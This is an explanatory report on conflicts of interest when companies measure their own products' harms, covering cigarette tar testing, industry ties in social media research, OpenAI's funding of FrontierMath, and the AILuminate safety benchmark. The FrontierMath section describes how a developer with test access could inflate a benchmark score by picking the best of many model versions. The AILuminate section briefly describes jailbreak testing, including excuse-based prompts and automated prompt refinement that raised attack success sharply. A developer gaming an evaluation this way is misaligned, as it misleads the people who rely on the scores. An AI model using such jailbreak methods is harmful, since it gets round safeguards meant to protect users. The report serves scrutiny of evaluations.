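# Conflicts of interest when companies measure the harms of their own products

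## How harm is measured, and why companies often do the measuring

A harm measurement is any procedure for quantifying the harm a product causes. It can be a survey of users about whether strangers have threatened them, a count of abusive posts, a laboratory test of cigarette smoke, or a set of test questions for an AI model. Regulators, courts, journalists and customers use these numbers to decide whether a product is safe enough.

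For many products, the harm figures come from the company that sells the product. A company is the sponsor of a measurement of its own product if it pays for, designs, runs or supplies data for that measurement. Testing by the maker is first-party evaluation, and testing by someone outside the company is third-party evaluation. First-party figures are often useful, but they have a weakness because the sponsor usually benefits when the harm looks small.

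### The parts of a harm measurement

The first step in measuring a harm is to choose which harm to ask about and how to define it, which is known as problem framing. The second is to choose a metric, the quantity that will be reported, by deciding what to count and what total to divide the count by. The third is to choose a sample, because nobody can examine every user or every message. The remaining steps are to run the test, set a pass mark (the score at which a product counts as safe enough or a danger counts as present), and decide what to publish.

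AI tests have the same parts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or data, with a scoring rule, that developers use to compare products or versions. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), written for the European Commission's research centre, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings. They concluded that no benchmark is neutral, because technical decisions about data and scoring involve value judgements.

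Suppose an app has one million users, and 80,000 of them receive at least one insulting or threatening message in January. By the simplest measure, 8 percent of users were affected. Each row below changes one measurement choice and keeps the rest the same.

| Part | A different choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harm defined | Threats only, without insults (40,000 people) | 4% |
| Thing counted | People who complained to the company (40,000) | 4% |
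| Total | Only the 500,000 users who opened their inbox | 16% |
| Sample | Adults only (30,000 of 750,000) | 4% |
| Tester | The company asks through a pop-up in the app, and half of the victims keep quiet | 4% |
| Pass mark | A limit of 10% in place of 5% | 8% passes, where it would have failed |
| Publication | The company repeats the survey in the school holidays, finds 4%, and publishes only that | 4% |

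The company is not lying as long as it labels each figure correctly. The effects of these choices also multiply. If half of the abused adults received threats, the company could report that threats reached 2 percent of adults, or that abuse of any kind reached 16 percent of the people who read their messages. The second figure is eight times the first, though both describe the same app in the same month. Counting messages instead of people can change the figure far more. If the app carried 100 million messages and 200,000 were abusive, the company could report 0.2 percent. This is the same type of figure as prevalence, the platforms' usual estimate of the share of all content views that were of rule-breaking content.

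### Conflict of interest, bias and fraud

A person has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose from the result of a judgment they make, here about the size of a harm. The term describes the person's position, not how they behave, so a laboratory manager whose bonus depends on low readings has a conflict of interest even if every reading is right.

A measurement is biased if it consistently errs in one direction, and collecting more data in the same way will not correct it. A company's interest in the result can cause bias, but so can habit, cheap equipment or an old convention that nobody has rechecked. Fraud requires someone to knowingly invent data or state something false. A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to check a figure for bias, but it does not prove bias or fraud.

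Most of the difficult cases involve no fraud. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, use the term "design bias" for study choices that make a convenient finding more likely. One example is the choice of threshold for the p-value, the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the product had no effect. Meta's researchers accepted p-values below 0.1 as evidence that the company's platform improved well-being. Collaborations that looked for harm to the 2020 US election used a stricter rule that corrects for the number of outcomes tested. In one of these studies, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6 percent drop in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it, so the study reported no significant effect, although the result would have counted as significant under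 the rule used for benefits.

The election researchers followed ordinary good practice in making the correction, because their study had many outcomes. The problem is that the two papers applied different standards, which a reader of only one paper could not see.

### Why the company does the measuring

The most obvious reason companies measure the harms of their own products is that they have the data. By removing abusive posts, a platform also learns what kinds of abuse circulate and how often. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare outside researchers' position to a world where only oil companies had the data on fossil fuels and the climate. A company also knows how its product works and has a sound commercial reason to find faults before customers do. According to the same account, technology companies have far larger research budgets than the best-funded academic laboratories, and they pay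 for much of the academic work too.

The law seldom requires anyone but the company to measure a product's harms. In *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission* (1996), an official's history of the cigarette tests, Peeler wrote that in the United States industry testing under government rules was common, while testing by a government laboratory at taxpayers' expense was highly unusual. The newer Digital Services Act in the EU and Online Safety Act in Britain also leave the duty with the company. Eriksson and colleagues note that both require the largest platforms to audit their algorithms regularly. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking is Broken* that AI developers face no equivalent of the proctors, identity checks and appeals used in a university entrance exam.

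### The cigarette machine

Cigarette companies measured their own products decades before social media companies did. In the 1950s American manufacturers advertised the tar content of their brands, each using its own method, in a contest that became known as the "tar derby". They stopped in 1960 under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 1966 the Public Health Service judged that less tar probably meant less harm. The FTC then allowed tar figures in advertisements again if they came from a standard procedure, the Cambridge Filter Method, and in 1967 the agency's own laboratory began testing cigarettes.

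Harold Pillsbury, who worked in that laboratory, set out the steps in Pillsbury (1996), *Review of the Federal Trade Commission Method for Determining Cigarette Tar and Nicotine Yield*. An independent firm bought two packs of every variety in each of 50 places around the country. Staff kept the cigarettes at a fixed temperature and humidity for at least a day, then fitted them into a machine with 20 openings. The machine drew a puff of 35 millilitres over two seconds, once a minute, until a butt of 23 millimetres remained (longer if the paper around the filter was long). A pad caught the particles in the smoke, and staff weighed it before and after. The rating came from a subtraction, averaged over 100 cigarettes:

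tar = total particles − water − nicotine

The FTC meant its smoking machine to rank cigarette brands under identical conditions, not to imitate a person. "No two human smokers smoke in the same way," the agency said in 1967. The ranking would have been a fair guide if each person had smoked every brand in the same way.

Smokers did not, and the reason lies in the filter. Kozlowski, O'Connor and Sweeney (2001), in *Cigarette Design*, identify ventilation as the main innovation behind the low-tar cigarette. Rings of tiny holes in the filter let in air, which dilutes each puff. Among 32 American brands, the share of air in a puff ranged from 0 to 83 percent. A smoker who needs a certain dose of nicotine can make up for the air with bigger or more frequent puffs, a habit known as compensation. If a puff contains *d* percent air, full compensation by volume alone takes this much extra:

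extra puff volume (%) = 100 × *d* / (100 − *d*)

The vents in Marlboro Light, the best-selling light cigarette, made each puff 23 percent air, so a smoker could offset them by taking a puff 30 percent larger, or 45 millilitres instead of the machine's 35. Across 32 studies of real smokers, the average puff was 43 millilitres, enough to almost cancel the effect of the vents. Smokers also took a puff every 34 seconds, nearly twice as often as the machine.

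At 83 percent air, the formula gives a puff of 206 millilitres, which is impractical. But smokers could also cover the ventilation holes, which sat 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end, within reach of lips and fingers. Most smokers did not know the holes existed. When researchers taped over all the holes on one cigarette rated at about 4 milligrams of tar, the machine's tar reading rose from 4.4 to 12.6 milligrams. The effect varied considerably by brand. Covering the holes with fingers raised smokers' intake of carbon monoxide by 85 percent on a brand rated at 1 milligram of tar, but made no difference on Marlboro Light.

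Estimates of how much blocking the vents raises tar also depended on who ran the test and how. With half the vents covered, tar from "ultra-light" cigarettes rose by 63 percent in a 1983 study and by 27 percent in a 1998 industry experiment. The machine in the 1983 study took 48-millilitre puffs every 44 seconds, while the industry's scientists kept to the official settings. Kozlowski and colleagues suspect that this difference in puffing explains the gap, though the industry may also have picked cigarettes that were less sensitive to blocking.

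Average tar readings for American cigarettes, weighted by sales, fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997. Yet in 2001 a panel of experts found no evidence that half a century of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

### What the tobacco industry designed

The record is mixed on whether the industry wrote its own test. Researchers at the American Tobacco Company chose the puff settings, somewhat arbitrarily, in a 1936 paper. But the procedure the FTC adopted came from C. L. Ogg, a chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, who published it in 1964. Ogg told Pillsbury that he had watched smokers with a stopwatch and measured butts from hotel ashtrays, and that he had found no such thing as an average smoker. His puff settings matched the 1936 ones exactly. He may have settled on a familiar convention for lack of anything better, though nothing in his own account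 confirms this.

The FTC ran the test itself for twenty years. It closed its laboratory in 1987, mainly because of cost, and a laboratory owned by the manufacturers took over, using the same procedure, with unannounced inspections by Pillsbury. The flaw was already two decades old, so the change of tester did not cause it.

In 1966 most cigarette manufacturers argued for reporting tar per puff as well as per cigarette, according to *Ignoring puff counts* (Kozlowski, Whetzel and colleagues, 2008). Lorillard objected, and the FTC published only the figure per cigarette. A cigarette that burns faster gives the smoking machine fewer puffs, and therefore less tar, even if the smoke is the same. Among 12 leading Canadian brands, tar per cigarette fell from 22 to 19 milligrams between 1969 and 1974, or about 14 percent. But the number of puffs also fell, from 9.8 to 8.8, so tar per puff fell by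 only about 4 percent.

The first two major vented brands, Carlton and True, went on sale in 1964 and 1966, before the FTC began official machine testing (Kozlowski, O'Connor and colleagues, 2006, *Maximum yields might improve public health—if filter vents were banned*). The companies therefore didn't invent the vented filter to beat the test, but the test then gave every manufacturer a reason to add vents.

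The tobacco industry designed the cigarettes and applied the words "light" and "ultra low" to ranges of machine readings. By convention, a cigarette was "low tar" if it measured 15 milligrams or less, so a design change that lowered the reading by one milligram could qualify a brand. Companies also knew that smokers could take in more than the machine measured. An industry paper of 1978 described a "marketing opportunity" in a cigarette that would give a low machine reading but deliver more to the smoker. In the Federal Register (2008) notice that ended the FTC's support for the method, Commissioner Jon Leibowitz wrote that the companies had never shown the agency their decades-old research on this difference. A federal judge had ruled in 2006 that they falsely marketed light cigarettes as less harmful. The method itself was biased, though a regulator with no stake in cigarette sales had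 adopted it in good faith. The companies' deception was in what they said and withheld about it.

The FTC voted 4 to 0 to withdraw its guidance, effective 26 November 2008. All four major American manufacturers opposed the decision. Philip Morris warned of a new tar derby if each company could pick its own method, which was a fair point given what happened in the 1950s. But the FTC considered the existing figures "confusing at best" and likely to mislead.

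Europe still uses a closely related test from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The industry had more influence over this version, because a research body dominated by tobacco companies does the technical work behind ISO's tobacco standards. A Dutch court found that the method takes too little account of smokers who cover part of the filter. In April 2026, however, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that the anti-smoking foundation behind the case could not rely on any other method to have cigarettes withdrawn from sale, according to the court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) puts emissions in real use at two to three times the official figures. The foundation runs TabakNee, so it also has an interest in the results.

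### Questions to ask about a company's figure

Anyone who has to judge a company's measurement of its own product can ask, in this order:

1. Who paid for the measurement, who designed it, and who had to approve it before release?
2. Which harm did the designers ask about, and which neighbouring harms did they leave out?
3. What did they count (events, views or people), and what total did they divide by?
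4. Which people, languages and situations do the data cover?
5. Who set the pass mark, and had they already seen the results?
6. Did the product behave during the test as it does in ordinary use?
7. Which results did the company publish, and which did it keep to itself?
8. Is there evidence that the company's interest moved the result, such as a sponsorship effect, the tendency of company-funded studies to reach conclusions that suit the company?
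9. Could someone with nothing to gain have controlled the choices that mattered most?

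## Finding out who paid for, designed and approved the measurement

Different parties may pay for a measurement, design it and approve its release. A university may run a study with public money and still depend on a company for the data. A non-profit may publish a test that a company has paid for and already seen. A reader who looks only at the authors' names would miss both arrangements.

### Where to look

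A reader can start with the published report, checking the authors' affiliations, the funding statement, the acknowledgements, the declaration of competing interests and the note on where the data came from. The reader can then look up each author in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly papers that shows past affiliations, funders and co-authors. Meta and Google also publish lists of people who have won their research grants and fellowships, and many academics post a CV. It helps to note the year of every tie, because journals ask only about recent ones. If the records leave something unclear, the reader can ask the authors, preferably in writing.

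| Tie | Where to find it | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Funding and competing-interest statements, company award lists, CVs | Unrestricted gifts, consulting fees, shares |
| Past employment | Affiliations on earlier papers, CVs | Jobs that led to no publication, board seats |
| Joint papers | Author lists in OpenAlex | Joint projects that never reached print |
| Data access | Methods section, data availability statement | The terms of the agreement, and anything the company left out |
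| Free computing | Acknowledgements | Credits to a whole department or research centre |
| Advance sight of the test | The benchmark's paper or website | Which questions and answers the company has, and since when |
| Right to approve | Occasionally the methods section | The contract |

Finding the information in the top half of the table mostly takes patience. The bottom half is at least as important in AI testing, because outside evaluators often need the developer's permission to access a model, and the consortium behind the safety benchmark AILuminate includes AI companies.

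Data access can give a company as much influence as money, because the company can withdraw it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) report that X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. They also describe Social Science One, a programme through which Meta shared data with academics. The data arrived almost two years late, and several papers had appeared before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. The researchers had no other source to check the data against, so Meta's error carried over into their work. Nothing suggests that Meta left the users out on purpose.

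A study's use of a company's definitions is harder to spot than its use of the company's data. If a platform supplies the software that labels posts as political or untrustworthy, it has in effect decided what the study counts. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a critique of research done jointly with Meta, argues that peer reviewers cannot do their job if authors do not disclose that they relied on the platform in this way.

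A company's right to approve a study is the hardest tie to find. Meta had to approve every experimental design in its joint research with academics on the 2020 US election. Outsiders know this because the project had an independent observer, which most projects lack, who called the arrangement "independence by permission". In October 2026, a lawsuit against Meta over harm to minors revealed internal messages about a study of young people that the company was running with the University of Chicago. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Meta's researchers complaining that the legal department was "trying to block or redesign" the study. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve a version with questions only about "social support/positive outcomes". They had also understood that the lawyers would not accept any study that followed the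 same people over time.

O'Connor is one of Bak-Coleman's co-authors and a critic of the technology companies, and the messages are a small part of a much larger set that the plaintiffs want to make public. But Meta's staff wrote the words she quotes. If the study had come out in a form that suited the lawyers, readers would have seen a university's name on it and had no way to learn what the lawyers had removed.

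Tracing ties can also go wrong, as it did with the same documents. They record a goal at Meta of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to worse mental health among teenagers. Some people then suspected academics who had criticised Haidt, including the psychologist Candice Odgers. She replied in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (Odgers, 2026) that Meta does not fund her research and has never approached her about what she says in public. The technology writer Nick Heer read the unsealed notes and found no direct reference to her (*Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, Heer, 2026). An executive had also hoped for a hostile review from a "Gellman", presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman, who says nobody at Meta contacted him about Haidt. A tie is a payment, job, joint paper or contract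 that can be dated, not a company's wish to recruit someone or a person's agreement with the company.

### What 295 social media papers disclosed

The most thorough search of this kind so far covers research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 papers, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four of their sister journals. They searched titles and abstracts for "social media" or the names of the big platforms, and kept the papers that formed a connected body of work.

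For each author, the team listed every year in which that person worked for, received money from, or published with employees of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn). They found these ties in OpenAlex and the companies' award announcements, and checked every job and grant by hand against another source. A paper had a disclosable tie if at least one author's tie fell within the period covered by the journal's disclosure rules. That period is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*, so a grant that ended four and a half years before publication would count only at *Science*.

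By this test, 49 percent of the papers had a disclosable tie. Only 20 percent revealed any tie to the companies, even counting affiliations and acknowledgements, and only 13 percent declared a competing interest. Of the 227 papers whose authors stated they had no competing interests, 42 percent still had a disclosable tie. The gap between 49 and 20 percent is the source of the headline on Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), although the headline overstates the result. The study covers seven elite journals, and its authors say they don't know whether the pattern holds in more specialised ones.

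The 49 percent does not mean that companies paid for half the research. Earlier joint work was the most common kind of tie, followed by funding, and employment was rare. A tie to any of the four companies counted, so a paper about Twitter qualified if one author had recently published with someone at Microsoft. The authors defend this on the ground that a study of a competitor's product also warrants disclosure, which is reasonable, but it makes the category broad. Team size matters too. Only 21 percent of the individual authors had a tie. If teams of three formed at random, the share with at least one such author would be

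1 − 0.79³ ≈ 51%

which is close to the figure for papers. Real teams do not form at random, but the sum shows how a minority of researchers can touch half of a literature.

The team added up each author's years of company funding and joint work, counting each company separately, and found that a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the total. One author's total was 33 years. Authors with three or more papers in the sample were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Papers with ties drew about twice as much attention as the rest, including citations in policy documents. It is unclear whether the extra attention comes from better data, company publicity or the standing of the researchers.

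In a 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues described academics who named a company as a funder and, in the same article, declared no competing interests. They do not accuse these academics of hiding anything, and they guess that many researchers regard such ties as irrelevant to their choices. This is plausible, but readers need the information either way, and the journals ask for it in their own rules.

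### Editors and reviewers

A company's money can also reach the people who decide what gets published. The team identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34 percent of these editors had a disclosable tie, compared with 21 percent of authors. Editors with ties recent enough to declare handled 35 percent of those papers, and none of the papers mentioned the ties. In 11 percent of the cases where an editor had industry ties, the editor was also a current or recent co-author of the people who wrote the paper. The team found no such case among editors without ties, but the numbers are small (11 percent is about six papers).

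Reviewers are usually anonymous, but 82 had agreed to be named in print. About 30 percent of them had ties that the journals' policies cover. They may have told the editor privately, but the journals did not publish those ties.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues combine these rates to estimate that about 80 percent of the papers had a tie somewhere among their authors, editors and reviewers. This is their least certain number. They found ties among authors or editors for 194 of the 295 papers, or 66 percent, and the rest of the estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who gave their names. The estimate also counts a reviewer's old joint paper with a Google employee the same as a grant from Meta for the study itself.

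### Why the search undercounts

The team could test its method on the editors because many had posted CVs, which often list grants that never appear in a paper's funding statement. The team took every year in which a CV or another source showed that a company had funded an editor, and checked whether published papers and award lists would have revealed the funding. They would have revealed it for only 14 percent of those years. Meta accounted for 61 percent of the years they would have missed, and Google for 32 percent.

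The true share of papers with ties cannot be seven times as high, and much of the hidden funding probably went to people already found in the search through another grant or a joint paper. The 14 percent figure also has a wide margin, from 5 to 25 percent. Still, the error is mostly an undercount, because gifts, shares, consulting and board seats leave even fewer public traces than grants do.

A cruder comparison suggests the same thing. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its awards or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge Meta as a funder. The first figure is a count of people and the second a count of papers, and a student with a fellowship may never publish. But with several papers per career, one would expect more papers than people.

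Outsiders cannot check the individual ties counted in the 2026 paper, because its authors withheld the data to avoid identifying people. Their own declaration does set a good example. It lists a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018 on which one of them was a senior team member but received no money, conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for, and Microsoft funding and free cloud computing for a research centre to which two of them belong. Few declarations mention free computing. After the 42 percent result, a bare "no competing interests" is weak evidence. The authors suggest that researchers without ties state specifically that they have had no funding from, joint work with or employment by any social media company.

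### Ties and choice of topic

A company can influence a field without changing any result by supporting research on some questions and neglecting others. To look for this, the team grouped the papers by the earlier work they cited, which produced five clusters of 31 to 82 papers. If company ties were unrelated to topic, about half the papers in each cluster should have had one.

Ties were about as common as expected in the clusters on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. They were over-represented in research on people sharing misinformation, much of which consists of experiments where volunteers decide whether to pass on false headlines. They were sparse in research on platform dynamics, which studies how a network's structure affects what spreads. The misinformation cluster had nearly twice as many papers as the platform dynamics cluster, but each paper drew about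 half as many academic citations, so the misinformation cluster's weight came from its number of papers.

Research on why people share falsehoods leads to remedies such as warning labels and media lessons, while research on platform dynamics could lead to changes in the product. Companies in other industries have also paid for research into causes of harm other than their own products. Coca-Cola funded work on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. The research was often sound, but it still drew attention away from the companies.

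Bak-Coleman and colleagues say their data cannot show that social media companies steered researchers. A company might change what a scientist studies, or it might pick scientists who already study what it likes. Industry ties might also make researchers prominent, or result from their prominence. Data access could produce the same pattern without any plan, since platforms have shared far more about what users do than about how their algorithms work. And the mental health cluster, the subject on which Meta now faces lawsuits, showed no excess of ties. The finding is therefore weak evidence of steering, but it is a good reason to ask which topics a sponsor has not supported.

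### FrontierMath and the hidden sponsor

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred hard problems that measures mathematical ability, not harm. Its sponsor, OpenAI, therefore gained from a high score, whereas a company measuring its own harms gains from a low one. The case is still useful because so much of the arrangement became public, including contract terms that normally stay private.

Epoch AI, a research institute, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Its value depended on keeping the problems secret, because a model trained on them might recall the answers instead of working them out, a fault known as contamination. The more than 60 mathematicians who wrote problems signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems even by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25 percent, when earlier models had scored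 less than 2 percent (Fortune, 2025). The fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, released that day, was the first to mention OpenAI, thanking the company for its support.

A contractor on the project pointed this out in January 2025 in a post on the internet forum LessWrong, titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the comments and wrote that the institute should have "negotiated harder" for the right to tell them.

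Epoch AI later published the full terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI as its sponsor. It had asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before the launch of o3. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, without naming it, but Epoch AI told only some of them.

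The safeguards were weaker than they first appeared. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The set of 50 problems was unfinished when the controversy broke, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that the institute had not yet verified the 25 percent figure, although he personally believed it. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer objected that OpenAI would see even those 50 problems in advance, and he wanted a test on problems that nobody at the company had seen.

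As several commenters on the LessWrong post noted, a developer that promises not to train on a test can still use the questions and answers to score many versions of a model and keep the best. Competitors without the problems cannot do this. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and each has a 20 percent chance of solving any one of 300 problems. Luck alone will spread their scores by a couple of points either way, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 24 percent. The published score would then be about four points too high, even though nobody trained on the test.

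There is little evidence that any of this inflated OpenAI's results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that o3 scored lower than OpenAI had stated when Epoch AI ran its own test in April 2025, but a different version of the model or less computing time could also explain the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers 48 especially hard problems, 28 of which OpenAI had. OpenAI's later model GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 over two runs. It solved five of the 20 problems OpenAI had not seen (25 percent) and three of the 28 it had (11 percent). Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern. But eight problems are too few to prove much, and they concern a later model than o3.

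OpenAI's score may have been honest, so *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) goes further than the evidence when it argues that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But in December 2024 nobody outside the arrangement could tell whether the score was honest, or knew there was a reason to ask. Journalists had told readers that AI companies could not train on the problems because they were unpublished. One commenter on LessWrong objected to the concealment, though not to Epoch AI taking OpenAI's money or to OpenAI having the solutions, and expected people to trust the institute less from then on. Others thought that some mathematicians had joined believing they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI. Losing trust is serious for a benchmark that depends on experts' goodwill, even if every score is right. A safety test with a hidden sponsor would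 lose trust in the same way, and the public would be relying on its result for protection.

Epoch AI promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the outset, and it has largely done so. It now states on the benchmark's website that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The notice also appears where the data is republished, for example in Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Disclosure did not make the test accurate, however. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the institute found errors in 42 percent of the problems and released a corrected version in June 2026. Nothing suggests that the errors favoured OpenAI, but keeping problems secret to prevent contamination also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes.

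In July 2026 the institute also launched a separate collection of unsolved problems, which it developed independently and owns outright. Anyone can buy access to the programs that check the answers, on the same terms. OpenAI was the only company that had done so at the launch, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

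## Checking which harms the measurement asks about

An accurate measurement can still miss the harm that matters if its designers chose to ask about a different one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a possible sign of this across a whole field, where company ties were concentrated in research on why people share falsehoods. A single measurement can be checked in the same way, by looking at which harms it covers.

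A reader can start by listing the harms people accuse the product of causing, using sources the company does not control, such as lawsuits, regulators' complaints and press reports. For AI products, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts reported incidents into 13 categories of harm. It rates single incidents, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. The reader can then list the harms the measurement covers, going by its definitions rather than its headings. For each harm that appears only on the first list, the reader can ask what reason the designers give for leaving it out and who benefits from the omission.

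Many gaps have innocent explanations, since no test covers every harm. A gap is more suspicious if other people already measure the missing harm and fixing that harm would cost the sponsor money.

### What AILuminate tests

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that grew out of a project to test computing speed. Version 1.0 came out in December 2024. Testers send a chatbot prompts meant to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable content, and count how often it complies. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, set out twelve hazard categories in three groups:

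- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass harm such as nerve gas.
- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property.
- **Contextual** (a problem in some applications only): sexual content, and specialised advice on health, law, money or elections.

In the specialised advice category, a response fails if it gives advice without a disclaimer, and graders ignore whether the advice is true. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and adds "consult a doctor" therefore passes, while one that gives the right dose without a warning fails. Anyone who saw "health" on the list of hazards would probably expect the reverse. Graders can apply the rule without medical training, but developers can also satisfy it easily by having the chatbot add disclaimers.

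The self-harm category similarly permits responses that encourage someone to smoke cigarettes, because smokers do not smoke in order to hurt themselves.

### From prompts to a grade

MLCommons hired three outside suppliers, chosen from more than 25 candidates, to write the prompts. The suppliers wrote 24,000 in English, half for practice and half for the official test. Each half has 1,000 prompts per category, and MLCommons keeps the official half secret. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, while others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safeguards and offers an excuse, such as being a safety researcher.

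A panel of AI models judges whether each response breaks the rules. MLCommons trained some of these judges on responses that people had labelled. Three people rated each response, and the majority decided its label. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reports that the trial version, 0.5, relied on a single judge, Meta's Llama Guard. Meta also makes chatbots, and one reason Ghosh and colleagues give for using several judges is that a judge might favour its own developer's systems.

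The score is the percentage of responses that break the rules. The grade depends mostly on how that score compares with a reference:

ratio = chatbot's percentage of violations / reference's percentage of violations

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and using the worse of their two scores. A system is rated "Very Good" if its violation rate is at most 0.5 times the reference rate, "Good" if it is at most 1.5 times, "Fair" if it is at most 3 times, and "Poor" if it is higher. Only "Excellent" has a fixed standard, a violation rate of at most 0.1 percent.

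Suppose the reference breaks the rules on 2 percent of the 12,000 official prompts, or 240 times. A chatbot with 300 violations has 1.25 times as many as the reference and gets "Good". If small models improve and the reference falls to 120 violations, the same chatbot has 2.5 times as many and drops to "Fair", though its behaviour has not changed. This puts pressure on developers to keep up with the best small models, as MLCommons intends. But the grade compares a chatbot with its rivals and doesn't show how much harm it does. At least two of the small models will always get "Good" or better, however badly the whole field performs.

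MLCommons' FAQ *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes the grade "Good" both as a "competitive level of safety" and as the "minimum acceptable level of safety". Only the first description follows from how the grade is calculated.

The grades are also uncertain because the judges wrongly flag many harmless responses, and the resulting margin of error can span more than one grade. Part of this error cancels out because the same judges score the reference models.

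### What falls outside the twelve categories

Ghosh and colleagues are open about the limits of their list. They write that it "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm", only for sorting hazardous content in responses. Comparing the list with common complaints about AI gives these gaps:

| Harm left out | Reason given | Who could gain by the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bias against groups of people | Needs longer context or repeated interactions | Developers whose models treat groups differently |
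| Harm that builds up over a long conversation | Each test is one prompt and one response | Makers of chatbots that people use for hours, such as AI companions |
| False medical advice | Graders check only for a disclaimer | Developers who find disclaimers cheaper than accuracy |
| Attacks by expert users | Reserved for later versions | Developers with weak safeguards |
| Environmental damage | "Untestable" by this method | Developers with the largest data centres |
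| Job losses, and AI systems acting on their own | The benchmark is about "product safety" | Developers of the most advanced systems |

In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, defines product safety as covering hazards to users or from users, and calls it "near-term, practical, business value oriented". That scope is legitimate for a test meant to help companies buy chatbots, but the test's grade becomes misleading if a developer cites it as evidence that its AI is safe in general.

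The explanation for leaving out bias is weaker. Testing for bias usually takes more than one prompt, because a tester has to compare how a model treats different people, but it doesn't take a long conversation. The working group's own pilot study compares responses to pairs of single prompts that differ only in gender. HELM Safety, another set of tests described in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), already includes a bias benchmark called BBQ. A better explanation is that bias is hard to define in a way that everyone accepts. Ghosh and colleagues call it a "challenging hazard", and their pilot covers only stereotypes about men and women in American English. In January 2026, MLCommons' overview page for the benchmark still listed bias as excluded.

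Long conversations may be the most serious omission. A single reply to a lonely or delusional user can look harmless even when the pattern of replies over several weeks is harmful. AILuminate tests prompts about suicide, but each in a new conversation.

MLCommons has done the most to close the gap in testing against expert attackers. In a pilot study for the benchmark, the French company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps by refining them automatically. MLCommons then built a separate test of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI reports that most models scored "Good" or "Very Good" under normal conditions, but nearly all did worse under attack, some by a full grade or more. The draft jailbreak results identify models only by number, which MLCommons says is its policy for every benchmark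 still in development. For now, a buyer can look up many products' ordinary grades but not how they did under attack.

The AILuminate paper also includes a register of ways the benchmark could mislead people. Few sponsors publish anything like it. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) traces the register back to the developers of version 0.5, who had collected problems that could create a false sense of safety. Among the remedies listed as not adopted is a prominent statement that the test covers only a small part of what users might type.

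### Did the members shape the list?

In October 2023 MLCommons named Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first participants in the working group behind AILuminate, along with chip makers and three academics. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, more than 80 organisations have since taken part, including many universities, NASA and the research institute RAND. Google Research's *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* states that Google and other companies helped to pay for the testing platform. The first published results covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and sponsoring companies could choose to have their products included.

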